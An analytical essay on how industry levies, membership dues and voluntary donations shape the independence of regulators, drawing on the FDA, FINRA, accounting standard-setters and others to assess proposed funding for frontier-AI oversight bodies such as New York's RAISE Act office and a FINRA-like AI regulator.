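New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act charges AI developers for their own oversight. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to receive developers' safety reports and write detailed rules.

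Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the department to divide the office's operating expenses, "including all direct and indirect costs", among large frontier developers in pro rata shares. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year and it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has paid its share and filed a disclosure statement.

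That is a strong penalty for not paying, but the Act is much less precise about how much each company must pay. Section 1428 does not specify what a "pro rata" amount should be proportional to, and it sets no cap for each company.

The choice of base could greatly change how much each developer pays. If the office costs $10 million a year and five developers are liable, equal shares would be $2 million each. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $1 billion a year, but only 0.0005 per cent for one whose corporate group earns $400 billion. Shares based on revenue would make the largest group pay for almost everything. The department will have to choose the base, which gives the developers a strong reason to lobby it.

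The small number of payers creates another risk. If the cost were split equally among five developers and one stopped operating in New York, each of the other four would have to pay a quarter more. The office would keep its income, but the four companies would be annoyed and some legislators would probably worry. The EU can spread the cost of a departure over about two dozen services.

### AI levies are still rare

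New York's charge is unusual because it applies to companies for building frontier models. OpenAI's possible DSA fee would pay for supervision of ChatGPT as a search engine, and the number of people who search with it is a poor indicator of how dangerous the underlying model is.

The EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to pay a supervisory fee like the one in the DSA. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act that included a narrower user fee. Some providers of high-risk systems would have paid for assessments that the Commission organised before the systems went on sale. A fee like that does not fund permanent staff to look for problems that no company has asked them to examine.

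### Drug companies help to write the terms

None of these newer charges has existed long enough to show whether it changes a regulator's judgement, but American drug companies have paid fees for drug reviews for more than thirty years. Until 1992, taxpayers paid for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide whether new drugs were safe and effective. Reviews often took more than two years, which frustrated companies and patients. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies so that it could hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to meet deadlines.

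A company pays a fee when it submits a drug application, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. In fiscal year 2025, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. Companies also pay annual fees for certain approved products. According to the FDA's fact sheets from the early 2020s, industry fees of all kinds supplied nearly half of its total budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs.

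The FDA's authority to charge these fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, its officials negotiate with industry associations over the fees and a "commitment letter" that lists the agency's goals. The original goals included acting on 90 per cent of standard applications within 12 months, later shortened to ten, and 90 per cent of priority applications within six. Acting on an application can mean rejecting it, so the letter does not commit the agency to any approvals.

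Only Congress can renew the fees, and it has done so every time, most recently until September 2027. But shortly before the money runs out, legislators receive a package that the FDA and the industry have already agreed on, and rejecting it would put many reviewers' jobs at risk. Although no company can punish the FDA for a decision by refusing to pay, the companies together help decide how the agency works.

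The law limits the industry's influence. The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps public spending on drug review above a minimum level, so legislators can't simply replace public money with industry money. Since 2007 the agency has also had to consult patient and consumer groups during the fee negotiations and publish minutes of its meetings with industry.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

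In *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002), Congress's General Accounting Office found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees, 3.10 per cent were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47 per cent of those approved in the eight years after. With so few withdrawals, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

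Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that the FDA's approvals had become concentrated in the weeks just before its deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal as drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

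These estimates are very imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could be small or very large. Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the result. Carpenter and colleagues revised their data and maintained that the pattern remained. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

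A later study by a separate team, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017), found a similar pattern among 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 were later withdrawn or received a black-box warning or safety alert. Such events were about 1.9 times as frequent among products approved close to a deadline. They were less than half as frequent among products reviewed in under 200 days, so speed alone does not explain the higher rate near deadlines.

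Difficult cases might explain part of it. A drug with puzzling trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be still under review when the deadline approaches, and it may also be more dangerous. Nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, and statistical adjustments can only partly correct for this.

### Was it the money or the deadlines?

The FDA reviewed all the drugs in the study by Downing and colleagues after the fees began, so the existence of fees can't explain why those approved close to a deadline had more safety problems than the others. Deadlines can explain the difference if reviewers who are short of time settle doubts in the drug's favour.

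In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues asked whether the FDA's reviews became faster because the agency had more staff or because industry was paying for them. They found that total resources mattered more than whether the money came from fees or from taxpayers. If so, Congress could have achieved most of the speedup with public money.

Deadlines unrelated to fees can also affect decisions. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators in several countries approved more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays. Drugs approved at those times had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths. No company had negotiated these informal deadlines, and the regulators apparently just wanted to finish pending work.

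But the fees and the deadlines were linked politically, even if their effects can be more easily separated statistically. American law had set a 180-day limit for drug reviews since 1962, and the FDA routinely missed it. The agency took deadlines far more seriously once they were part of a deal that paid its staff and came up for renewal every five years. Fees may not have made reviewers favour the companies that paid them, but they gave the industry the bargaining power to get deadlines that the agency took seriously.

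The bargain may also have been worth it. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs gave patients far more years of life than the 56,000 they treated as an extreme upper limit on the years lost. Their estimate covers the whole package of fees, staff and deadlines, so it does not show that the deadlines were necessary. An AI regulator would also have to be careful with the comparison, because a dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it and the FDA can withdraw it, whereas nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

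Legislators can charge an industry fees without making the fees expire every five years or letting the industry negotiate the regulator's performance goals. The DSA's fee comes with neither condition. A regulator that reviewed AI models before release would probably face strong pressure for deadlines, because a developer can lose its lead if a release is delayed by a few weeks. If deadlines were needed, legislators could set them separately from the levy and allow extra time for difficult cases, so that a reviewer who had doubts about a model could take longer without putting the agency's budget at risk.

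They would also need to be careful about what the levy may pay for. For the first ten years, the FDA could spend its drug fees on reviewing applications but not on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale, and Congress did not lift most of the restrictions until 2007. The industry's money therefore went towards faster approvals, and safety monitoring depended on whatever Congress chose to provide. New York's charge covers the cost of administering the RAISE Act, which mostly requires developers to publish and report information about their own models. Legislators might have to change the law before the charge could pay for the state's office to test those models independently.

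## What do membership dues and voluntary contributions do to independence?

A company can stop paying membership dues by resigning, whereas it can escape a levy only by leaving the market or persuading legislators to change the law. The body may require its members to pay, but its worst penalty is usually expulsion, which doesn't deter a company that already wants to leave. Voluntary contributions are even less secure, because nobody owes them. Some dues, however, work like a levy because the law requires membership. Nearly all American stockbrokers, for example, have to join their self-regulator, FINRA, and pay its membership fees.

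### What one resignation can cost

Large members usually pay the most, because dues tend to follow revenue or size. Suppose an AI standards body spends $10 million a year and has six members:

| Member | Dues now | Dues if A leaves and the others fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | $4.0m | – |
| B | $2.0m | $3.3m |
| C | $2.0m | $3.3m |
| D | $1.0m | $1.7m |
| E | $0.5m | $0.8m |
| F | $0.5m | $0.8m |

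If A resigned, the body would lose 40 per cent of its budget, and the others would have to pay two-thirds more to make up the difference. B would then have more reason to leave. If B left too, C's bill would reach $5 million, two and a half times what it agreed to pay. The body would probably cut its staff long before that.

If F resigned over the same grievance, the body would lose only 5 per cent. The staff therefore have much more reason to worry about A's reaction than F's, even if the rules give each member one vote.

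Equal dues would reduce the loss from any one exit to a sixth of the budget, but might be too expensive for small members. A cap on the largest share is a compromise. The United Nations, for instance, caps any one country's share of its regular budget at 22 per cent. If a member at that cap stopped paying, the others would have to pay 28 per cent more to cover the loss.

### The Partnership on AI

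The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings companies, charities and universities together to write guidance on AI. It started with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. Companies that join now make an annual contribution, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. The main corporate contributions are not earmarked, so a company can't use them to pay for a project and then steer it. The board must have equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, who do not decide what individual projects conclude.

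These rules are sensible, but a company still has influence because it can decline to renew its funding. The rules may even make its departure more damaging, because unearmarked money can pay for salaries and rent across the whole organisation, while losing a project grant mainly affects one project.

Partnership on AI received 53 per cent of its 2025 revenue from companies and 47 per cent from philanthropy, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). It is in a much better position than the Oversight Board, which relies on Meta, because it could probably survive in a smaller form if either group stopped giving.

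Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), its tax filing for 2024, gives some indication of how much the organisation depends on a few large donors, which the split does not show. Donors contributed $33.3 million between 2020 and 2024. American tax rules require it to add up whatever each donor gave beyond 2 per cent of the Partnership's total support, a threshold of about $700,000 over the five years. This excess, which leaves out gifts from governments and certain public charities, came to $15.0 million, or 45 per cent of all contributions.

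The large donors' full share must be higher, because this figure leaves out the first $700,000 from each of them. If there were ten, they gave about $22 million, or two-thirds of the total. The calculation doesn't identify them, so an outsider can't tell how many were companies.

For long periods, the Partnership has also spent more than it received. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, which collects the Partnership's tax filings.

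| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $7.5m | $0.8m | $6.6m |
| 2018 | $10.2m | $3.0m | $13.9m |
| 2019 | $6.1m | $7.2m | $12.8m |
| 2020 | $7.7m | $8.5m | $12.0m |
| 2021 | $6.0m | $8.5m | $9.6m |
| 2022 | $6.6m | $8.0m | $8.1m |
| 2023 | $6.5m | $8.0m | $6.6m |
| 2024 | $9.0m | $8.4m | $7.2m |

The Partnership's net assets fell by more than half between 2018 and 2023. Some of this decline was probably intentional, since the founding grants covered several years and the Partnership had hardly any staff to spend them on at first. Revenue recovered in 2024, and net assets at the end of that year equalled about ten months of spending. In May 2026 Partnership on AI (2026) announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders, which would cover about three weeks of spending at the 2024 rate.

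### Why Access Now left

The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, after about a year as a member. In its letter, the group complained that civil society's role was shrinking and said it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it did not expect a body with such varied members to support one.

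The letter does not mention funding, so it is not evidence that companies bought influence. But the resignation does illustrate an imbalance between the members, which equal seats on the board don't remove. The Partnership requires annual contributions only from its for-profit partners, so it loses some credibility when a charity resigns in protest, but loses money as well when a company does.

Companies can also choose not to join the Partnership, whereas a levy on frontier developers would be compulsory. The Partnership's 2025 list of partners includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Anthropic or xAI.

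### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a more straightforward industry body. It develops safety practices for the most capable models, supports research and helps companies share information about threats. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), each company has one representative on the six-member board, and all six work on policy or responsible AI at their companies.

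In its first year, which ended in June 2024, the Forum received $2,000,000 in membership dues and only $1,096 from other sources, according to a copy of its tax filing published by Siviq. Revenue rose to $3 million the following year. The Forum does not publish what each member pays, but an equal split of that revenue among its six members would be $500,000 each. The first year's figures are consistent with that amount, since the four founders would have paid $2 million in total, and the Forum was still owed exactly $500,000 in June 2024.

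If the dues are equal, one resignation would cost the Forum a sixth of its income, and each remaining member would have to pay $100,000 more to make up the loss. Companies this rich could easily afford that. New members must also commit to at least three years of financial support, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, which should make it harder for them to leave over a single disagreement.

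The main limit on the Forum's independence is its board. Member companies don't need to threaten to leave the Forum to influence it, because their own employees on the board already approve its direction. This is acceptable for a forum in which companies exchange technical advice, and the Forum openly calls itself "industry-supported", but it would be a poor arrangement for a body that had to rule against one of the six companies.

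### The AI Safety Fund lost its intermediary

The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers to study dangerous capabilities and test models. The fund began in late 2023 with contributions from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn also contributed. The Forum puts the total at $12 million in its annual report.

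At first, a separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund, which put some distance between the companies and the researchers testing models like theirs. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* explains that the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The Forum, whose board consists of AI companies' staff, now oversees grants for independent research on AI companies' products.

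The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. There is no public evidence that the companies blocked a grant or softened a result. Some of the work, such as a test of whether models can help people troubleshoot experiments with viruses, is clearly useful to outsiders. Even so, the Forum should have looked for another outside administrator. It plans to spend the rest of the $12 million, less than $3 million, on narrowly defined projects. Researchers who hope for another grant now know that the companies' own association will decide who gets one.

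### American accounting rules after Enron

Accounting standards offer a longer record of what happens when contributions become compulsory. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) is a private body that writes the accounting rules for American companies. Before 2002, it relied partly on donations from accounting firms and companies, and partly on sales of its publications. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which replaced the donations with a compulsory fee. Listed companies above a certain size pay in proportion to their stock market value, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, reviews FASB's budget each year.

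The FASB's treatment of stock options is probably the best before-and-after comparison. In the early 1990s it proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense, which would have reduced reported profits. Companies objected fiercely, the Senate passed a resolution against the proposal 88 to 9, and the FASB backed down. In 2004, with its new funding in place, it adopted the rule even though the House of Representatives had voted to restrict it.

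The fee may have helped, but by then the scandals had made strict accounting more popular, many companies had started to expense options voluntarily, and international standard-setters had already adopted a similar rule. The opposition in the 1990s also came largely through Congress, which the FASB would have had to worry about however it was funded.

The fee gave the FASB little protection from Congress in a later dispute. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of a House committee pressed the board's chair to relax the rules on valuing assets at market prices. The board issued changes within about three weeks.

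### International standards still rely on goodwill

The IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards more than 140 jurisdictions use, has no equivalent power to charge companies. Its International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes those standards, and since 2021 a second board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), has set rules for reporting on matters such as climate risk. The foundation gets its money from jurisdictions, companies, audit firms and other users, and from licences and subscriptions. Some countries raise their contribution through a domestic levy, but no international law requires them to pass the money on.

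Donors to a standard-setter may expect something in return. In 2001 Enron was considering giving $500,000 over five years to the foundation's predecessor. Its chief accountant wanted to know whether the money would bring formal or informal access to the process, according to an e-mail from Enron's auditor that became public the following year.

Free riding is a more ordinary problem. The IFRS Foundation complained in a presentation on its funding that everyone benefits from its standards but not everyone helps pay for them. A country can adopt the standards without contributing.

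The IFRS Foundation lost £1.6 million in 2024, which it attributed mainly to one-off technology spending and income below target (IFRS Foundation, 2025). In November 2025 its managing director, Michel Madelain, expected it to lose another £5 million that year and wanted long-term funding agreements to replace voluntary donations (Bloomberg Tax, *Accounting Rulemaker Set to Lose $6.5 Million, Needs New Funding*, 2025).

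The IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records a surplus of £1.3 million instead of the loss, and attributes it to cost savings, some late contributions for 2024, and postponed technology projects and recruitment. Income still fell from £68 million to £66 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Accounting, ESG Body Cuts Costs, Seeks Funding (Correct)* (2026). The foundation cut staff costs by 15 per cent and will gradually reduce each board from 14 members to 10. Its reserves of £49 million, about nine months' income, let it make these changes without a crisis.

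### An American threat over funding

On 10 September 2025 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, warned that the IASB needed "full, stable funding". Without it, he said, the SEC might have to review a 2007 decision, Thomson Reuters reported. That decision lets foreign companies listed in the United States use international standards without reconciling their accounts with American rules. Reversing it would be expensive for those companies and would damage the foundation.

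Atkins had a legitimate reason to raise the issue. According to Cooley's *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support*, the SEC cited the foundation's ability to secure stable funding for the IASB in its 2007 decision. The trustees now have to fund two boards, and one could distract them from the other.

But Atkins was also using the foundation's finances to influence what it worked on. Accounting Today's *SEC aims to renew global coordination of accounting, auditing standards* reported that the SEC was pressing the foundation both to improve its funding and to place less emphasis on sustainability. He didn't have to withhold any money, because he could use the foundation's dependence on voluntary contributions as an argument and access to American markets as leverage.

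The foundation replied that its two boards have separate funding, and it has kept both. It has since approved a five-year financing plan for each, according to ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Approves 5-Year Operating and Financing Plan for ISSB*. The ISSB's seed funding ends in 2026, but philanthropic, government and other contributors have committed money for 2027 to 2031. The boards are smaller now, but the programme of cuts began in 2024, before Atkins's speech, so their size is not clear evidence that the pressure worked.

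### Britain's gambling levy

Britain recently made a similar change in gambling regulation. For years, gambling companies' licences required them to donate to research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, but the rules set no minimum and some companies gave only token amounts. Much of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that commissioned services and research. A few large operators supplied most of its income and could change how much they gave.

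In 2022 NHS England, which runs the health service, decided to stop taking GambleAware's funding for its gambling clinics, partly because patients were uncomfortable with treatment that the gambling industry had paid for.

A statutory levy replaced the donations in April 2025. Operators pay between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of their gross gambling yield, which is roughly what they keep from bets after paying winnings. Online companies pay the top rate. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year, around twice what GambleAware had recently received in donations. Half the money goes to treatment, 30 per cent to prevention and 20 per cent to research, and public bodies decide how to spend it.

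NHS England now accepts money that comes from companies whose donations it had refused, but the companies no longer choose who receives it.

The change also moved control to the government. Ministers set the levy's rates and chose the bodies that distribute the money. GambleAware decided to close by the end of March 2026, and charities that had relied on GambleAware had to apply to the new public funders. Researchers should therefore be in a stronger position than before when they criticise betting companies, but may be in a weaker one if their findings embarrass a minister. The levy is too new for anyone to know whether research findings have changed.

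### Two press regulators, two kinds of dependence

Britain's newspaper self-regulator, the Press Complaints Commission, faced the exit problem in January 2011, when Northern & Shell, then the publisher of the Daily Express and Daily Star, stopped funding it. The commission could no longer handle complaints about the publisher's papers and had no way to make the publisher return.

The commission's successor, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), is also funded by publishers. A separate body that the publishers control, the Regulatory Funding Company, collects their subscriptions and agrees IPSO's budget. The people who judge complaints therefore don't handle individual publishers' invoices, but the industry still decides how much its regulator can spend. Membership contracts make it harder for publishers to leave suddenly, but they don't bind those that never joined, such as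 the publishers of the Guardian and the Financial Times.

Impress, a rival regulator whose members are mostly small publishers, could not cover its costs from their fees. Most of its early funding, about £3.8 million over four years, came from a charitable trust set up by the family of Max Mosley. The money passed through a second charity, the Independent Press Regulation Trust, which was meant to keep the donor at a distance. Mosley had won a privacy case against the News of the World in 2008 and then campaigned for stricter press regulation. Publishers objected to Impress's funding when they challenged its official recognition in court, but the High Court rejected the challenge in 2017.

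Considering only funding, IPSO has more reason than Impress to be lenient, because publishers who dislike strict rulings pay for it. No publisher could do much damage to Impress by withholding its fee. But Impress has depended on a donor with strong views about the press, and its members could not replace that donor's money. IPSO's income comes from more sources, though it depends more on the industry.

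### The World Health Organization

Governments can leave a body they fund or stop paying it. The World Health Organization receives assessed contributions, which member states owe under a formula based mainly on the size of their economies, and voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and others. Assessed contributions have covered less than a fifth of its recent budgets. Donors earmark most of the rest for particular diseases, programmes or countries.

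Polio eradication has long been one of WHO's largest programmes, mainly because donors give money specifically for it. WHO's leaders can't move that money to a neglected area, even if they think it would do more good there.

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in 2022 to raise assessed contributions, or membership dues, to half of its core budget by 2030–31. They raised them by 20 per cent for 2024–25 and approved another 20 per cent increase for 2026–27. These increases give WHO more freedom to set priorities, but it would still depend on large members paying their share.

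The United States showed how weak that obligation can be. President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO on 20 January 2025, and it took effect a year later. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed for that financial year. It left with about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid. WHO can suspend the voting rights of a member that doesn't pay, but that penalty has no effect on a country that has left.

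The United States had been WHO's largest government donor, and most of what it gave was voluntary. In May 2025, WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than the original proposal, and the organisation planned to cut more than a fifth of its workforce. Higher dues from other countries covered only part of the gap.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN's scientific panel on AI has a weaker claim to money than WHO does, because it has no assessed contributions of its own. When the General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, it asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources". The panel therefore shares staff and money with the rest of the UN, and any more ambitious work has to be supported by voluntary contributions or help in kind.

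Existing resources are also shrinking. The UN approved a smaller regular budget for 2026, and late payments by member states have repeatedly left it short of cash. The United States owes the largest share of dues, 22 per cent, and its government has rejected international control of AI. It can't cancel the panel by itself, but it has withheld the part of its dues that it attributed to programmes it opposed.

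Voluntary contributions could make up for this, but they would create a new dependence on donors. A government or foundation might pay for a study of AI and jobs but not one of military AI, and the panel could then have plenty of evidence on jobs and very little on military AI. The panel could reduce this risk by accepting only contributions to a common fund and publishing every donor's share. It would probably raise less money that way, since donors often want to choose what they pay for.

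## Would an industry-funded self-regulator for AI be independent?

A government can stop companies from resigning from a self-regulator by making membership compulsory. Nearly all US brokerage firms must join and pay for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator under government supervision. In 2026 Google, the head of its AI laboratory and the US Treasury secretary all supported something similar for AI. Such a body could be much harder for any one company to pressure than the Frontier Model Forum, because a developer could not stop paying without giving up the American market. But companies might still influence it together through its board, and the government could influence it through its budget.

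### How FINRA works

FINRA writes rules for its member firms, inspects them and fines them. It can also expel a firm, which usually puts the firm out of business. The fees it charges members depend mainly on a firm's revenue, number of registered staff and trading volume.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. Most of FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can also rewrite them and hear appeals against FINRA's penalties. It has less control over FINRA's finances. FINRA's own board approves the budget, and fee changes can take effect as soon as FINRA files them, although the SEC can suspend them.

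FINRA's board has 12 seats for public governors, 10 for the industry and one for its chief executive. FINRA allocates seven of the industry seats by firm size, according to its *Election Notice* (2026). Three of these go to small firms and one to a mid-size firm, so the largest firms can't take all seven.

The public majority is weaker than it looks, because industry governors help choose the public governors who are supposed to outvote them. The whole board appoints the public governors from a list that its nominating committee draws up. The board's chair also comes from the industry. InvestmentNews' *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg* reported that he is the chief operating officer of Raymond James, a large brokerage firm, and that he won re-election in July 2026.

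FINRA (2026) said in an account of its March board meeting that it keeps fines separate from its operating budget and restricts how it spends them. Otherwise it might be tempted to fine firms in order to pay its staff.

### FINRA wants an industry majority

The public majority stems from a 1996 SEC finding that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly, and that dealers on that market had exercised undue influence over NASD's regulatory work. The SEC ordered NASD to meet 14 requirements, including substantial public and non-industry representation in its governance.

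On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The smallest permitted board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive. Industry governors could also hold majorities on the committees for nominations, finance and regulatory policy, though not on the audit committee. Governors could serve for nine consecutive years instead of six.

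In support of the change, FINRA points out that NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, which removed the conflict of interest at the centre of the 1996 case. It adds that professional staff, not governors, decide whom to pursue, and that the SEC would still supervise FINRA. But brokerage firms still pay for FINRA and still prefer lighter rules, and the public majority protects against that conflict too.

The SEC published the request for comment on 10 November. If the SEC agrees, the standard example of an industry-funded regulator with a public majority will lose that majority.

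### Is FINRA too lenient?

FINRA's critics think it is too lenient, especially towards large firms. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) collects several of their complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over ordinary investors. Brad Bennett, who used to run its enforcement department, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply with the rules.

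FINRA has also been slow to use some of its powers. In the first year that it could label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, based on public records of complaints and regulatory problems. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities disputes, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and one year is a short trial. Still, it is hard to explain the difference between 13 firms and none by differences of judgement alone.

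Small firms complain of the opposite problem, that FINRA treats them more harshly than larger firms. In 2025 FINRA brought 103 formal actions against firms with 150 or fewer representatives, 27 per cent more than the year before, even though its total disciplinary actions fell. The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System* (2026) took these figures from a law firm, whose chair thought they supported the complaint. They don't prove it, because small firms make up most of FINRA's membership and may have weaker compliance departments. The same article cites research in which about 30 per cent of brokers FINRA had sanctioned were still active in the industry within two years. That figure is also ambiguous, because many sanctions are not meant to end a career.

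FINRA runs the arbitration system that handles most disputes between investors and brokers, and is considering changes to it. PIABA's *FINRA Seeks to Revamp Controversial Arbitration Rules* quotes a critic who calls the possible changes the industry's "wish list". PIABA represents investors' lawyers, who earn their living from these disputes.

The 2008 financial crisis exposed more serious failures. FINRA and its predecessor had regulated brokerage firms belonging to Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford, who ran two of the largest investment frauds in American history. A review that FINRA's board commissioned found that staff had received several warnings about Stanford years before his business collapsed. But industry funding can't fully explain these failures, because the SEC, which Congress funds, had also received detailed warnings about Madoff and failed to stop him.

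All of this evidence is weaker than the research on American bank examiners, in which state and federal officials scored the same banks. Nobody has compared FINRA's decisions with those of a publicly funded regulator that inspected the same brokerage firms at about the same time. FINRA's record gives reason to worry about leniency towards large members, but it can't show how much of any leniency comes from fees, how much from the board and how much from the large firms' better lawyers.

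### Two bodies that need approval for their budgets

Congress has given government agencies more control over the budgets of two other private overseers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the electricity grid. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The PCAOB is not a self-regulator, because auditors neither run it nor provide most of its money, but its funding resembles what some people propose for AI.

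| | FINRA | NERC | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Brokerage firms | Companies that supply electricity to consumers, in proportion to use | Mostly listed companies, in proportion to stock market value |
| Who must approve the budget | Its own board | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), for the American share | The SEC |
| Who chooses the board | The board appoints public governors; member firms elect most industry governors | Representatives of NERC's members elect independent trustees | The SEC |

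NERC's standards were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress later allowed FERC to make them compulsory. FERC has generally approved NERC's budgets, which have grown to more than $100 million a year. But after FERC's auditors questioned whether some of NERC's activities fell within its legal role, a 2013 settlement set written criteria for what the compulsory charge could cover. This is a reasonable use of budget approval because it keeps a private body from charging an industry for whatever it likes, without giving FERC a way to punish particular findings.

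The PCAOB's experience is more worrying. Its budget rose for several years, but under Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chair in 2025, the SEC cut it from about $400 million to about $362 million for 2026. The new budget also cut the PCAOB chair's pay by about half. The companies that pay the PCAOB's fee had no power to make these cuts. The SEC had also already replaced the PCAOB's leadership after the changes of president in 2017, 2021 and 2025.

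No law guarantees the PCAOB a minimum budget, so an industry that wants a weaker overseer can lobby the SEC, which approves the budget, instead of withholding its own payments. A 9 per cent cut need not weaken inspections, and the PCAOB's board members had been earning far more than the SEC's commissioners. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate.

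### What the 2026 proposals would do

According to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, the Frontier Model Forum lacks the legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight that a supervised self-regulator has. The 2026 proposals would add these in different ways and at different speeds.

Google published its framework in June. According to Mark Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Google adopted FINRA's structure and called the new body a "FARO". The FARO's rules would cover both foreign and American models. In the long run, Google wants each country to test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals.

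Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave more detail in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He expects the money to "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need to hire excellent engineers and run large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

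Hassabis doesn't explain who would set each company's contribution or how many seats the industry would get. The voluntary phase is the riskiest for the body's independence, because a company could withdraw both its models and its money while the staff were still deciding how strict the tests should be. Kahn reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary participation but wants a precise plan for making the system compulsory, as well as independent audits of whether companies meet its standards.

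The developers would also help write the early tests. Hassabis wants the body to eventually build its own private tests, partly so that companies cannot train their models to pass them. Building those tests will be much easier if the body's budget is secure before it stops needing the companies' help.

A few days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprinted the article, described the plan as an attempt to satisfy two industries. Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks. AI companies wanted more predictable treatment from the government, which had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily and had pressed OpenAI to change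 another model before release. Both industries would help set the safety standards. The regulator's funding source was unclear.

Putting the SEC in charge would have some advantages, since it has decades of experience with self-regulators. But it would not guarantee that several independent commissioners decide each matter. Under the SEC's *Commission Quorum Requirement*, a single commissioner can decide a matter if every other seat is vacant or every other commissioner has a conflict of interest.

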